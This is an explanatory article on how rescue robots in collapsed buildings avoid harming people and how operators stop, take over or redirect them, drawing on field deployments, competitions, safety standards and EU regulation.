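# Safety and human override in human-robot teams for urban search and rescue

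## What do rescue robots do after a building collapses, and who works with them?

Urban search and rescue means finding, freeing and first treating people trapped in collapsed or damaged structures. Fire brigades and specialist teams do most of this work with saws, dogs, listening devices, heavy machinery and their hands. Since 2001, some of them have also used ground robots, which roll, crawl or walk through the debris, and drones, which fly over or inside it. Each robot normally has an operator, who drives or supervises one or more robots, usually from a distance. Rescuers are often much closer, working on the same rubble, and someone trapped under it may be unable to get out of a robot's way. The robots therefore have to avoid hurting people, and people need ways to override the robots. An override is any human action that replaces what the robot was about to do.

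### The collapse site

When a tall building fails, its floors often drop flat onto one another. Rescuers call this a pancake collapse. It leaves few voids, the pockets of space that a leaning slab or a solid piece of furniture holds open and where people can survive. At Champlain Towers South, a block of flats near Miami that partly collapsed in June 2021, rescue teams had listening devices, long-reach cameras, thermal cameras and detectors for hazardous materials. According to Firehouse's *Fire Technology*, most of this equipment was of little use because the floors had pancaked. In the part still standing, the remaining stairwell had pulled six inches away from the wall beside it, and engineers checked the columns floor by floor before firefighters could go far inside.

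Debris also keeps moving. When a parking garage in Lower Manhattan partly collapsed in April 2023, the New York fire department pulled all its people out because the building was still coming down, according to FOX 5 New York's *FDNY deploys robotic dog for first time in collapsed garage search*. Earthquakes also bring aftershocks. Commercial UAV News, a trade publication, reported more than 200 in the first two days after the twin earthquakes that struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026.

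Dust and smoke blind cameras, and concrete and steel weaken radio signals. Robots lose contact even in much easier conditions. In January 2011 NIFTi, an EU-funded research project on human-robot rescue teams, set out crashed cars and debris in a large garage at the Dortmund fire department's training centre and had professional first responders explore it with ground robots. In *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues reported lost signals, weak batteries, too little bandwidth for the video, and damage from obstacles and the cold. Three people drove the robot with the project's own interface on a planned 15-minute task, and two of the runs ended early, after 10 and 13 minutes.

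Rescuers have little time to find survivors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Search and Rescue* puts the limit at 48 hours, after which the chance of finding anyone alive is close to zero; Commercial UAV News puts it at 72 hours. These are rules of thumb, and some people survive longer. About five days after the Venezuelan earthquakes, rescuers were still trying to reach a security guard in an underground garage. His wife told reporters that they had made contact with him and got him water, according to CBS News' *Rescue teams in Venezuela race to save security guard trapped under building* (2026). Still, searching the wrong part of the pile or waiting on a stalled robot leaves a team less time to reach survivors.

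### What the robots do there

The most obvious job for a rescue robot is to search gaps too small or too dangerous for a person and send back pictures, sometimes with sound or heat readings. After the Mexico City earthquake of September 2017, a team from Carnegie Mellon University took a snake robot, a long jointed machine that crawls through narrow openings, into a collapsed building. Whitman, Zevallos and colleagues (2018), in *Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake*, report that the robot showed two voids that ordinary search cameras could not reach, and that the team could confirm an open area was empty. Knowing that a space is empty lets rescuers dig somewhere else.

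Robots also map and inspect structures. A drone or ground robot can carry cameras or a laser scanner through a damaged building, and software turns the data into a three-dimensional model that engineers study from outside. Flying Magazine's *How NYC Agencies Used Drones to Assess an Unstable Building* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the fire department flew small drones before sending people into a Manhattan high-rise that city officials feared might collapse. In Venezuela, a local mapping company used drones to build digital models of three 1950s bridges so that engineers could judge whether they were safe for relief traffic.

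Rescue robots are also often described as relaying radio signals and carrying loads, but the evidence for these two jobs is weaker. A drone can hover and pass signals between teams that cannot reach each other directly, and it can carry small loads such as first-aid kits or water purification tablets. Commercial UAV News says drones could have done both in Venezuela, but it doesn't document a case. Ground robots carried heavy loads over mud and debris at a rescue-robot competition in Guangzhou, China, in October 2026, which shows that they can do it on a prepared course.

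Rescuers still often find survivors by listening for them and using dogs. After a building collapsed in Brooklyn in November 2026, they heard a voice, got an alert from a dog and dug survivors out, according to FireRescue1's *‘We’re not going to stop’* (2026).

### The people around the robot

In July 2011, the NIFTi project ran 45-minute missions at Dortmund with a full team of six people, one ground robot and one drone. The settings included a multi-storey residential building that was supposed to be on fire. Three people sat in a remote control post: a mission commander, who led the team; the ground robot's operator; and a mission specialist, who studied the drone's video. The other three stood in the field, within sight of the robots: the drone's pilot and a safety observer for each robot. A safety observer, whom NIFTi called a "safety director", follows or watches a robot on site and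 may stop it.

Orders and information went mostly through the commander. If the control post wanted to see behind a wall, the commander radioed the drone's operator, who flew it there. Kruijff and colleagues found that in the most effective teams the commander always led the radio traffic. When pressure rose and a team had no firm protocol, people began to get orders from several people at once and lost their shared understanding of the site. A robot may get contradictory orders for the same reason, which complicates an override.

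The safety observers understood the robots' surroundings best because they could see the robots directly, while the ground robot's operator had a camera feed. The person most likely to notice that a robot is about to hit someone is therefore often not the person controlling it, and a radio warning takes seconds. Giving the observer a stop button removes that delay but puts one more person on the unstable ground.

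Rescue robots also work around people outside the robot team, who are busy with their own work and may not know what a passing machine will do next. Police1's *NYPD officers, FDNY firefighters search rubble after Brooklyn building collapse kills 8* (2026) describes hundreds of responders at the Brooklyn site, with power saws, dogs and heavy equipment. Some of the people on the rubble are not professionals. Saltman, Soares and Araujo (2026) reported in *Venezuelans scour collapsed buildings by hand while government machinery stands unused* that survivors were digging by hand nearly a week after the Venezuelan earthquakes, while a government excavator stood idle for lack of fuel. Safety around a robot cannot depend on such people wearing a high-visibility vest, carrying a radio or knowing the safety briefing.

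Trapped people are the hardest to protect from a robot. Someone pinned under a slab can't step aside when they see a robot coming, as a warehouse worker can. They also have no stop button and may be hidden under dust.

### From remote driving to full autonomy

How much an override changes depends on how much the robot was doing by itself. In teleoperation, the least autonomous mode, the operator drives the robot remotely, movement by movement, and the robot decides almost nothing. This is tiring for the operator. In NIFTi's January 2011 trial, users spent about half their time on navigation and about a third of the remaining time looking for a way through. Their video refreshed fewer than eight times a second, which is too slow for safe teleoperation.

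With waypoint control, the operator picks a destination and the robot drives there. NIFTi's operators could select a point or a landmark on a screen, or give a spoken command. A robot that takes "Go to the car" literally will try to drive to the middle of the car, so the project's software calculated where around a car a robot could stand to look through a window, and sent it to one of those places.

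In directed autonomy, the robots choose and carry out tasks themselves, while a person sets priorities or assigns some of the tasks. A supervisor might mark a stairwell as urgent and let three robots decide which of them goes there and which keep searching the ground floor. One person can supervise several robots this way, but knows less about each. Under full autonomy, a robot would work unsupervised after the start, deciding where to go, what to report and when to come back.

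A robot's level of autonomy can change with the terrain. The same robot may follow waypoints down a clear corridor and need a driver at the first heap of bricks. Kruijff and colleagues cite a half-joking rule that any robot that goes into the field will fall short of its intended autonomy, and people will have to make up the difference. David Woods and other researchers named the rule after Robin Murphy, a pioneer of rescue robotics.

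### Stop, takeover and redirection

A person can override a robot by stopping it, by taking over the driving or by giving it a different goal.

The simplest override is a stop. Suppose a ground robot is backing away from a wall and a firefighter is kneeling behind it. The safety observer triggers the emergency stop, a button or command that immediately brings the robot to a safe state, whatever its task. For a ground robot on a level floor, that usually means standing still, but a safe state is harder to choose for a drone or a robot halfway up a staircase.

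In a takeover, a person assumes direct control of the robot, and returning control to the robot is called handback. In December 2011, Italian firefighters tried NIFTi's robots in a real road tunnel filled with debris, crashed vehicles and smoke. Those driving the ground robot had 45 minutes of training. They all let the robot do most of the driving at first, then took over about five metres in, where the path got harder and there was more to look at. Kruijff and colleagues could not tell whether the firefighters took over because the autonomous navigation was slow and sometimes failed, or because they didn't trust it. Users often could not see whether the robot had reached its goal, or why it had failed to.

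Redirection changes the robot's goal or task, but the robot still drives itself. For example, a robot may be heading to the far end of a corridor when a search dog alerts at the stairwell. The mission commander orders the robot to the stairwell, and it plans its own route there.

Stopping a robot, taking it over and redirecting it require different things of a person. To stop a robot, someone needs only to see the danger and have a working button. To take over, a person must be able to drive the robot and know where it is and which way it faces at that moment. Redirecting a robot takes no driving skill, but it requires an overview of the whole search, because sending a robot to one place leaves another unsearched. When orders travel by radio, all three fail if the link is lost, so a robot also needs a safe state to enter when it loses contact.

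### Robots at real disasters

Interest in rescue robots grew after the Oklahoma City bombing and the earthquake in Kobe, Japan, both in 1995. In Discover's *After Disaster Strikes, a Robot Might Save Your Life*, Murphy says she believes people were probably still alive deep in the rubble, where rescuers could not reach them in time. The article dates the first use of rescue robots in a disaster to 11 September 2001, hours after the attacks on the World Trade Center.

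After the earthquake of 24 August 2016 in Amatrice, central Italy, the Italian fire brigade called in TRADR, another European research project, with two ground robots and three drones. The team's task was to make three-dimensional models of two partly collapsed fourteenth-century churches so that engineers could plan how to prop them up, not to look for survivors. Robohub's *Human-robot disaster response team successfully deployed robots in earthquake damaged monuments* (2016) describes the labour involved. Operators drove the ground robots remotely, entirely out of sight, and for part of the mission one robot filmed the other so that its driver could manoeuvre in a tight space over a weak connection. When a drone had to fly through a hole in a church roof, two other drones hovered nearby and filmed it, while an assistant watched their video and gave the pilot directions.

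After crews left the Manhattan garage in 2023, the New York fire department sent in a four-legged robot and then drones. They found the body of the garage's manager and provided information on the condition of the steel beams, according to NBC New York's *FDNY Drone Video Shows Devastating NYC Collapse Aftermath*. It was the department's first operational use of the robot dog. In a briefing transcript published by the City of New York (2023), officials said the robot was mainly for work with hazardous materials and was "not made for rubble piles".

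New York City's fire department has kept practising with robots. In April 2025 it and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, ran a three-day drone and robot course for police and fire crews from the area (DroneXL, 2025).

The Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026 killed more than 5,000 people. *Saving lives during Venezuela's twin earthquake catastrophe* (Goering, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of buildings were damaged or collapsed, many of them with a weak lower storey that makes a pancake collapse likely. Carnegie Mellon's snake robots worked in the coastal city of La Guaira from 30 June to 3 July. *'Snakebots' assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026) describes a tethered robot that a person steers much like playing a video game. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* adds that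 one team member drove the robot remotely while rescuers and civilians watched the images, and that he also had to repair it between failures. The team found no survivors, but this is weak evidence about whether such robots can find people, because the search began six days after the earthquakes, well past both the 48-hour and 72-hour survival windows.

Mexican rescuers in La Guaira also flew two Israeli-made drones into places too dangerous to enter. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli Drones Aid Earthquake Rescue Efforts in Venezuela* (2026) calls the drones "critical" to the effort but gives no results to support this.

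Where published accounts of these disasters describe how the ground robots moved, a person was driving. More independent robots usually appear in competitions, though news coverage can make it hard to tell how independent they are. At the Guangzhou final on 23 October 2026, 29 teams sent robots into simulated fires and disaster zones and directed them from a distance. People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026) does not report how much the robots did unaided. The two European projects make a better comparison, since several of the same institutes worked on both. Their ground robot could navigate by itself in the 2011 tunnel exercise, at least until the firefighters took over, but operators drove by hand in the churches at Amatrice five years later. An operator who is already driving has nothing to take over, so most evidence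 about takeover and redirection comes from exercises, competitions and simulators.

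## How can a rescue robot harm people, and what is the case that it is safe enough?

A fire chief who lets a robot onto the rubble accepts some risk to the people around it, and needs a reason to think the risk is small enough. Engineers call that reason a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a particular job in a particular place. The acceptable level of risk depends on the alternative, which at a collapsed building is usually sending in a firefighter or leaving a void unsearched.

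Researchers have proposed three broad arguments that a rescue robot is safe enough: that its software can rank safety above every other goal, that its crew can include enough people to watch it properly, and that control can pass smoothly to a person when it gets into trouble. Each argument addresses only some of the ways a robot can hurt people.

### What can go wrong

The most obvious hazard is that a robot drives or flies into someone. There seems to be no well-documented case of a rescue robot seriously injuring a survivor or a rescuer at a disaster. This is only mildly reassuring, because robots have worked at few disasters, mostly slowly and under manual control, and near misses may never be published.

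Competitions give a better idea of how often things go wrong. At RoboCup Rescue, teams search mock disaster sites for dummies. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004) studied videos of 12 runs from the 2003 contest, in which single operators drove the robots remotely, and looked for moments when a robot could have damaged itself, a victim or the surroundings. They report 52 such incidents, although their breakdown by type adds up to 53: 26 blocked or trapped robots, 15 slips and bumps, and 12 robots that had tipped over, become unstable or broken. If the runs lasted 20 minutes, as the preliminary ones did, there was an incident every four or five minutes on average. Many presumably endangered only the robot, but some robots drove on with debris caught in their mechanism, and that debris could have hit a victim.

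Scholtz and colleagues traced every incident to an operator who did not know enough about the robot's position, surroundings or condition. Two people reviewed the videos, and each missed incidents that the other caught. Only 71 percent of the incidents were found by both. A safety observer on a rubble pile may miss more, because the reviewers could replay the recordings and the observer sees each event only once.

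Emergency stops are another rough measure. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 missions on courses adapted from a contest for underground robots. Its figures work out to five emergency stops in about 37 hours of robot time. A stop may protect the robot rather than a person, so this rate doesn't measure injury risk either.

The harm a collision can do depends on the robot's mass and speed. The US defence research agency DARPA runs the Triage Challenge, a contest in which robots find and assess casualties. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) allow ground robots of up to 200 kg moving at up to 5 metres per second. A robot at both limits has 2,500 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed), as much as it would gain by falling 1.3 metres, and could kill someone. A 10 kg robot moving at half a metre per second has about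 1.25 joules and would normally do little more than nudge a person, unless it pinned someone who could not move.

Robots can also fall on people. A 9 kg drone, the heaviest that DARPA allows, would gain about 2,600 joules if it dropped from the contest's 30-metre ceiling, ignoring air resistance. Loss of control does happen at real disasters. Murphy's *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* describes a night flight at the Kilauea volcano in Hawaii in May 2018. Interference disrupted the drone's compass and motion sensor, and it began changing direction at random near power lines that were hard to see. The pilot, who had not flown that model for over a month, still completed the mission. A heavy ground robot that fails on a staircase is also a danger to anyone below it. *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, puts the average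 time between physical failures of ground robots at only 20 hours as of 2004.

A robot may also shift debris onto someone. There is no well-documented case of a robot setting off a secondary collapse, though Scholtz and colleagues give a robot pushing a wall too far as an example of what they were looking for. A small robot probably disturbs a pile less than a firefighter does, which is one reason to send it. This does not apply to large machines that clear rubble, because they are meant to move debris.

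The main danger in the air is a collision with another aircraft. After Hurricane Michael struck Florida in October 2018, two drone squads were mapping adjoining areas when one squad drew its area too wide. Both drones entered the overlap at the same time and altitude. One squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and abandoned its mission. Murphy could not establish whether the other squad had noticed. Many crewed aircraft, news drones and unauthorised flyers were also in the air. A collision with a helicopter would be far worse than one between drones because it could endanger the crew. In January 2025 a privately flown drone hit a firefighting aeroplane over Los Angeles and damaged its wing.

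Robots need people to look after them, and the best-documented hazard is that those people stand in dangerous places. At the World Trade Center in 2001, robots on a cable needed a dedicated person to manage the cable, and 54 percent of that work was helping the robot to a better position or getting it back out. A robot without a cable sent back only black images for 1 minute 40 seconds of a seven-minute run and then lost contact, and its team abandoned it. That was the safe choice, but it is harder to make when a team has only one robot. At Kilauea, drone crews worked roughly 160 to 400 metres from the volcano, carried respirators against sulphur dioxide and at one point were on duty for more than 24 hours.

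### Ranking safety above everything else

The simplest argument is that a robot will not hurt people if it always puts avoiding harm first. *Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2020) builds this priority into a hierarchy of robot needs, modelled on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. A robot first meets its safety needs, such as avoiding collisions. Next come basic needs such as energy and mobility, then the capabilities its task requires, then the needs of the team, and finally learning.

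They encode the order in a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that the robot's software runs repeatedly. Some branches try options one after another until one works, and others carry out steps in sequence until one fails. Because the safety check comes first, the robot responds to an imminent collision before it checks its battery, and it checks its battery before it picks up a load.

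The mathematics in the paper concerns teamwork more than safety. Yang and Parasuraman assume that a robot meets an average of λ = cn/s obstacles on each leg of a trip, where n is the number of obstacles in the area, s is the area the robot can sense and c is a constant. If the rescue site is a distance l away, the robot moves at speed v and each obstacle delays it by a time t, a round trip takes 2l/v + 2tλ on average. A robot that senses a larger area meets fewer obstacles unprepared and gets back sooner, so it helps to pair "carriers", ground robots that bring people out, with "observers", drones that see a long way. For the comparison, Yang and Parasuraman let the observers' sensing range approach infinity, which removes the delay from obstacles.

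The researchers then simulated four teams in a game engine, with ten five-minute trials for each. The simulation had no obstacles, and the observers could see the whole map. Carriers working alone moved at a tenth of an observer's speed, to allow for dangers they could not see. When the two kinds of robot cooperated, carriers doubled their speed and observers halved theirs. A carrier brought out eight people or objects per trip, and an observer brought out one. The mixed, cooperating team rescued the most and used less energy per rescue.

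Those inputs nearly settle the result by themselves. If an observer's full speed is 1, multiplying each robot's speed by its load gives a rough rescue rate for each team:

| Team | Speed × load, summed over the team | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six carriers | 6 × 0.1 × 8 | 4.8 |
| Three carriers and three observers, working separately | (3 × 0.1 × 8) + (3 × 1 × 1) | 5.4 |
| Six observers | 6 × 1 × 1 | 6.0 |
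| Three carriers and three observers, cooperating | (3 × 0.2 × 8) + (3 × 0.5 × 1) | 6.3 |

This ignores the observers' stops to recharge, but it fits the ranking that Yang and Parasuraman report. So the simulation mostly shows what follows if a drone's help lets a ground robot safely double its speed. It does not test whether putting safety first protects anyone, because they did not compare this order of priorities with another, measured rescues and energy but not collisions, and included no human team members. They propose for later work that robots should avoid collisions with people and shield them from dangers such as radiation. They also suggest, but did not build, an "Interruption Mechanism" that would let people stop a robot's current action, send it to an emergency task or do something critical by hand.

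Even a fully built version would have a problem with strict priority. Taken literally, strict priority means that the robot compares its options on danger first and uses their rescue value only to break ties. Suppose a robot can drive towards a tapping sound with a one-in-100,000 chance of injuring someone, or stay where it is with no chance of injuring anyone. It will stay, however likely the tapping is to come from a survivor. The risk of moving is never exactly zero on a pile full of rescuers, so the robot would be useless where people most need it.

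A designer can fix this by programming the robot to treat any risk below some threshold as zero. But then the safety case depends on the threshold, and the ranking is no help in choosing it. A threshold that is too low can also harm people, because survivors have little time. According to Murphy and colleagues, freeing a trapped person usually takes four to ten hours, and a robot that moves very slowly near every rescuer delays the start of that work.

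Strict priority also assumes that the robot can recognise danger. A safety check at the top of the tree cannot protect a person the sensors have not detected in the dust. It also assumes that some available action is safe, but a ground robot that stops in the only exit during an aftershock puts people in more danger than one that keeps going. Many drones fly back to their launch point when they lose radio contact. This is sensible in the open, but DARPA warns that it is hazardous indoors and makes a crash much more likely. It advises teams to have small drones land in place when they lose contact inside a building, which is better as long as nobody is lying underneath.

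The hierarchy also does not specify where human orders rank. If safety ranks higher, a rescuer cannot make the robot push past a hanging cable that it mistakes for a person, but if orders rank higher, a tired operator can drive the robot into someone.

### Putting enough people on each robot

Robin Murphy and her colleague Jennifer Burke start from the crew instead of the software. Their 2010 chapter *The Safe Human-Robot Ratio* asks how many people a robot needs if the team, bystanders and the robot itself are to stay safe. Their baseline is a short formula:

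people = robots + payloads + 1

A payload is the equipment a robot carries, usually a camera. One drone with one camera therefore needs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 people. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) describes such a crew in an account of Murphy's work after Hurricane Katrina in 2005: one person flies the drone, one looks at the pictures and one is the safety observer. Murphy found that one person could not safely fly a drone close to a damaged building and take photographs at the same time. The finding was unpopular because the larger crew made drones more expensive to run.

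Murphy and Burke start with the formula, then ask where each person has to look. They merge two jobs, or hand one to software, only if that can be done safely. In the drone crew, the pilot has to watch the aircraft, the camera specialist a screen, and the safety observer everything else, including power lines, helicopters and people walking underneath. No one person can watch all three at once. For one ground robot and one drone, each with a camera, the formula gives five people. NIFTi's team at Dortmund had six for the same pair of robots.

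Much robotics research has aimed to reduce the number of people needed per robot. According to *Gnirut* (Viganò and Sempreboni, 2018), Murphy and Burke complained that the field often ignored safety and assumed that fewer people per robot was good in itself. There are good reasons to want smaller crews, though. *Emergency Management Systems and Algorithms* (2019), a survey, points out that needing two or three people per robot limits how many robots a rescue effort can field. Each extra person near the rubble is also another person a collapse could kill. At the World Trade Center, fire chiefs wanted as few people in the danger zone as possible.

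The evidence for larger crews is decent, but it mostly concerns searching. Murphy and colleagues cite experiments with ground robots in which two operators working together performed nine times better than one. The result doesn't show that two operators hit fewer people. *Live Document*, an online survey of research on human-robot interaction, finds strong support for crews of at least two in field trials with mature robots, and partial support in competitions with more experimental ones. It also records the opposing view that one person could manage several sufficiently autonomous robots.

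Jean Scholtz, who led the RoboCup study, found some support for that view in a different setting, with vehicles that drove themselves most of the time. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, she used data on how long an operator needed to understand a vehicle's situation and how long it took to intervene. She judged that one operator could control two vehicles in both desert and woodland. This reasoning holds when interventions are rare and short, because they then seldom coincide. In a collapsed building, interventions are likely to be frequent and long, and one aftershock could put every robot in trouble at once.

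The number of people is also a poor guide to the state they are in. Murphy models an operator as having limited attention. The task, seeing through a robot's camera, and coordinating with other people all use it, and errors become likely when together they demand more than the operator has. In an emergency, fear and lack of sleep reduce the attention available. On their third night at Kilauea, a crew had to fly the same mapping mission three times because the drone did not record its images properly. They knew the site and the drone. Murphy presumed human error and could identify only one change, which was how tired the crew were.

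Her model also implies that each new crew member brings extra coordination work as well as help. The formula includes the people around a robot but not the links between crews. The near collision at Hurricane Michael arose between two squads whose areas overlapped. An attentive person prevented the crash, which supports having someone whose job is to watch the surroundings.

Murphy and Burke's formula dates from a time when flying a small drone and reading its video were both skilled manual jobs. Autonomy has since taken over part of that work. In the rounds of DARPA's contest where robots work beside medics, a team may run up to ten robots with a crew of six. If each robot carried one sensor package, the formula would call for 21 people. DARPA requires software to do all the casualty assessment, so one could set the payload term to zero, but the formula would still call for 11. Either the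 formula is now too cautious for such robots or the crews are too small to be safe. The contest is not enough to tell which, because it takes place on a closed course where the organisers' spotters do part of the watching.

### Passing control to a person without a gap

In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws, in order of priority: do not harm people, obey them, and protect yourself. Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods argued in *Beyond Asimov* (2009) that these laws wrongly place responsibility on the robot, which cannot understand "harm" well enough to be answerable for it, instead of on the people who build and deploy it. The paper proposed three replacement laws.

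The first law applies to people, who may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as their roles demand. For example, a mission commander may redirect the robot. A survivor may not, but the robot must still respond to the survivor by keeping its distance. The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can transfer control smoothly to a person and does not break the first two laws.

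The third law is the least obvious of the three and the most useful here. A robot that protects itself often protects people too, because a robot that keeps its balance does not fall on anyone. It also reacts faster than a remote operator. A ground robot moving at DARPA's top speed covers two metres in 0.4 seconds, which is too little time for a person to see the danger, decide and press a button. The robot therefore has to handle the first moments itself, then hand over control in a state the person can manage. For example, a drone with a failing sensor should hover steadily and report the fault, because if its autopilot simply switches off in mid-turn, the pilot has to recover an aircraft that is already falling.

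This argument deals with situations where stopping is dangerous better than strict priority does, because the robot must keep itself stable until somebody takes over instead of just freezing. It also covers the people and organisations around the machine. But it is a set of principles, and Murphy and Woods ran no experiment to measure whether robots built this way hurt fewer people. They also don't define "smoothly" numerically, so two manufacturers could build very different robots and both claim to comply.

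The argument also needs a person who is ready to take over and a working radio link. Murphy herself doubts that one person can be ready to take over for many robots. In slides for a NASA workshop, CRASAR (2015), the rescue-robot centre she directed, rejected comparing a drone supervisor to an air traffic controller, who watches many aircraft and deals with whichever has a problem. The comparison is weak because an airliner in trouble still has a pilot on board, while an autonomous drone has only the supervisor, who was just looking at something else.

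So the third argument depends on the second, and both depend on how often robots need help. For decades, they needed it most of the time. Murphy (2004) reports in *Trial by Fire* that operators drove all the World Trade Center robots by hand because of the site's complexity, the sensors' limits and what rescuers would accept. She told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that researchers first assumed rescue robots would be autonomous, then learned that people and robots had to cooperate. With better autonomy, robots will need help less often, but each intervention won't necessarily be safer, because an operator who takes control once a week has less practice than one who drives all day.

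### What a robot must demonstrate first

Independent tests could in principle replace some of this argument with evidence, but there is no single certificate a fire chief can use to confirm that a robot is fit to work among people on rubble. Performance tests, general safety standards, product laws and competition entry rules each cover part of the question.

The tests that most closely resemble rescue work come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the standards body ASTM International. Their work on rescue robots began in 2005 with a programme that covered sensing, mobility, navigation, planning, integration and operator control. In a typical test, an operator without a direct view of the robot drives it repeatedly over ramps, stairs or uneven blocks, or searches a maze with it, while testers record the time and the failures. Buyers can use the results to compare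 robots, and a robot that seldom tips over is safer to stand near. But the tests measure what a robot can do, not whether it is safe around people.

Test sites are also less demanding than a real collapse. According to Murphy and colleagues, the NIST course used at RoboCup does not fully reproduce the physical conditions of a disaster and does not test the conditions under which human teams work. Fire-service training sites often contain less metal than real rubble, so sensors, radios and remote stops can seem more reliable there than they would be in a real collapse.

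ISO 13482, an international standard published in 2014, covers the safety of people around personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things at home, carry a person or help someone walk. Manufacturers must identify hazards, reduce them and check that the protective functions work. But the standard excludes flying robots and those built for military or public-force use, and it is meant for surroundings far more predictable than rubble. A rescue-robot maker can use its method of assessing hazards, but complying with the standard would not prove that a robot is safe on a disaster site. *Working Safely with Robot Workers*, by Murashov, Hearl and Howard of the US institute for occupational safety, warns that robots working alongside people raise new safety problems, but its recommendations are for workplaces in general rather than disaster sites.

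In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers ground robots, while drones fall mostly under aviation law. It requires mobile machines that drive themselves to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely, stop and restart the machine, or bring it to a safe state. Manufacturers can assess many products themselves, but safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning need an outside assessor. The regulation does not require a test of whether an operator who is also supervising three other robots can use the remote stop in time.

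The EU's AI Act may add duties for makers of some rescue robots. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in a product that needs outside assessment. It also lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk, which could include a robot that ranks casualties. A robot that only follows waypoints and uses a conventional obstacle sensor may not count as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must let a person oversee them and halt them in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

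The 24 August 2026 version of DARPA's entry rules for the Triage Challenge final that November bars any team that cannot demonstrate that its robots keep a safe distance from casualties. Teams must also demonstrate working emergency stops before the event, and DARPA checks them again on site. Wireless stops must bring a ground robot to a safe state within 30 seconds, and the button on the robot must do so within five. Every team must be able to take manual control in an emergency. If a robot hits a casualty, the run ends at once. If it comes too close, somebody must stop the robot, but officials may let the run continue.

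These rules come closest to testing the whole system, because actors play some of the casualties and medics work among the robots. But they do not separately test how well people override a robot under time pressure. The stop times start when somebody triggers the stop, so they leave out how long a person takes to notice the danger and decide. Operators may well have to intervene in a hurry during a run, but DARPA gives no points for doing it quickly or correctly. The NIST and ASTM tests, ISO 13482 and the two EU laws do not measure this skill either.

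The scoring could even discourage intervention. In the rounds with medics, a team earns a 15-point bonus if its robots run autonomously for at least 60 percent of the time. Operators must keep away from their controls while the robots are autonomous, and each intervention counts as at least one second of manual driving. In a 30-minute run, a team could spend 12 minutes at the controls and still get the bonus, so briefly correcting a straying robot doesn't jeopardize it at first. But a team close to the limit has a reason to wait and see whether the robot recovers without help.

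## How does a rescue robot keep clear of people and give way to them?

An operator who waits to see whether a straying robot recovers is relying on the robot to avoid people by itself. The robot has to detect a person, predict roughly where they will move, choose how much distance to leave, and then slow down, stop or move aside. The later steps all depend on detecting the person. The emergency stop is a backup in case any of these steps fails.

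### Detecting people in dust and rubble

Most robots look for people with colour cameras. *STARC* (2025), which describes a system that shows rescuers what a robot detects behind a wall, calls cameras alone unreliable in the poor and changing light of firefighting and rescue. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, works in the dark, but it returns only sparse points without colour, and a partly hidden person may show up as just a handful of them. Thermal cameras detect body heat. Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble report in *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue* that one helped a robot from a US government laboratory in Idaho tell "live" victims from "dead" ones at a 2002 contest. But thermal cameras measure only surface temperature, so a slab hides a person from them too.

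Smoke interferes with lidar. *AF-RLIO* (2025) tested a small ground robot in dense artificial smoke outdoors. The smoke sharply cut the lidar's range and hid much of its view, and the readings recovered only as the air cleared. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) found that lidar-based positioning and mapping got worse in tunnel tests with a fog machine. Both teams added radar to compensate. They measured how well the robot tracked its own position, not whether it noticed people, and they used artificial smoke rather than concrete dust. The results still matter for keeping clear of people, because a robot that is wrong about its own position will also be wrong about where it last saw a firefighter.

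A person's posture also affects whether a robot detects them. Many detectors learn from recordings made for self-driving cars, in which people are mostly upright. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026) presents a dataset that combines lidar, colour and thermal images of people in rescue-like poses. Removing every example of a person lying down from the training data lowered most detectors' overall scores only modestly, but their scores on people lying down fell almost to zero, whatever the detector's design. A fire brigade comparing products by overall accuracy could therefore buy one that misses nearly all casualties who are lying down. A detector that combined all three sensors beat the average lidar-only one by 17 to 23 points at every distance, on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed people and false alarms.

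Detectors miss some people even in clear images. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors on aerial photographs. In clear conditions, they found 75 to 79 percent of the people in wilderness pictures taken from high up, and 88 to 89 percent in staged rescue scenes taken from lower down. None of the pictures showed a collapsed building. A moving robot gets many looks at the same spot, which helps if the misses are random, but not much if a dusty hand sticking out of the debris looks like debris in every frame.

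How cautious a detector should be also depends on what the robot uses it for. In the round of the Triage Challenge that scores teams on finding casualties, DARPA deducts half as much for a false report as it awards for a real find. A penalty is reasonable in a search because false reports send medics to the wrong place. When the robot is steering, an unnecessary stop delays it by a few seconds, but missing a person may kill them, so it should brake for things it would not report. However, a robot that brakes for every person-shaped heap of rubble will make little progress.

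### Predicting where they will go

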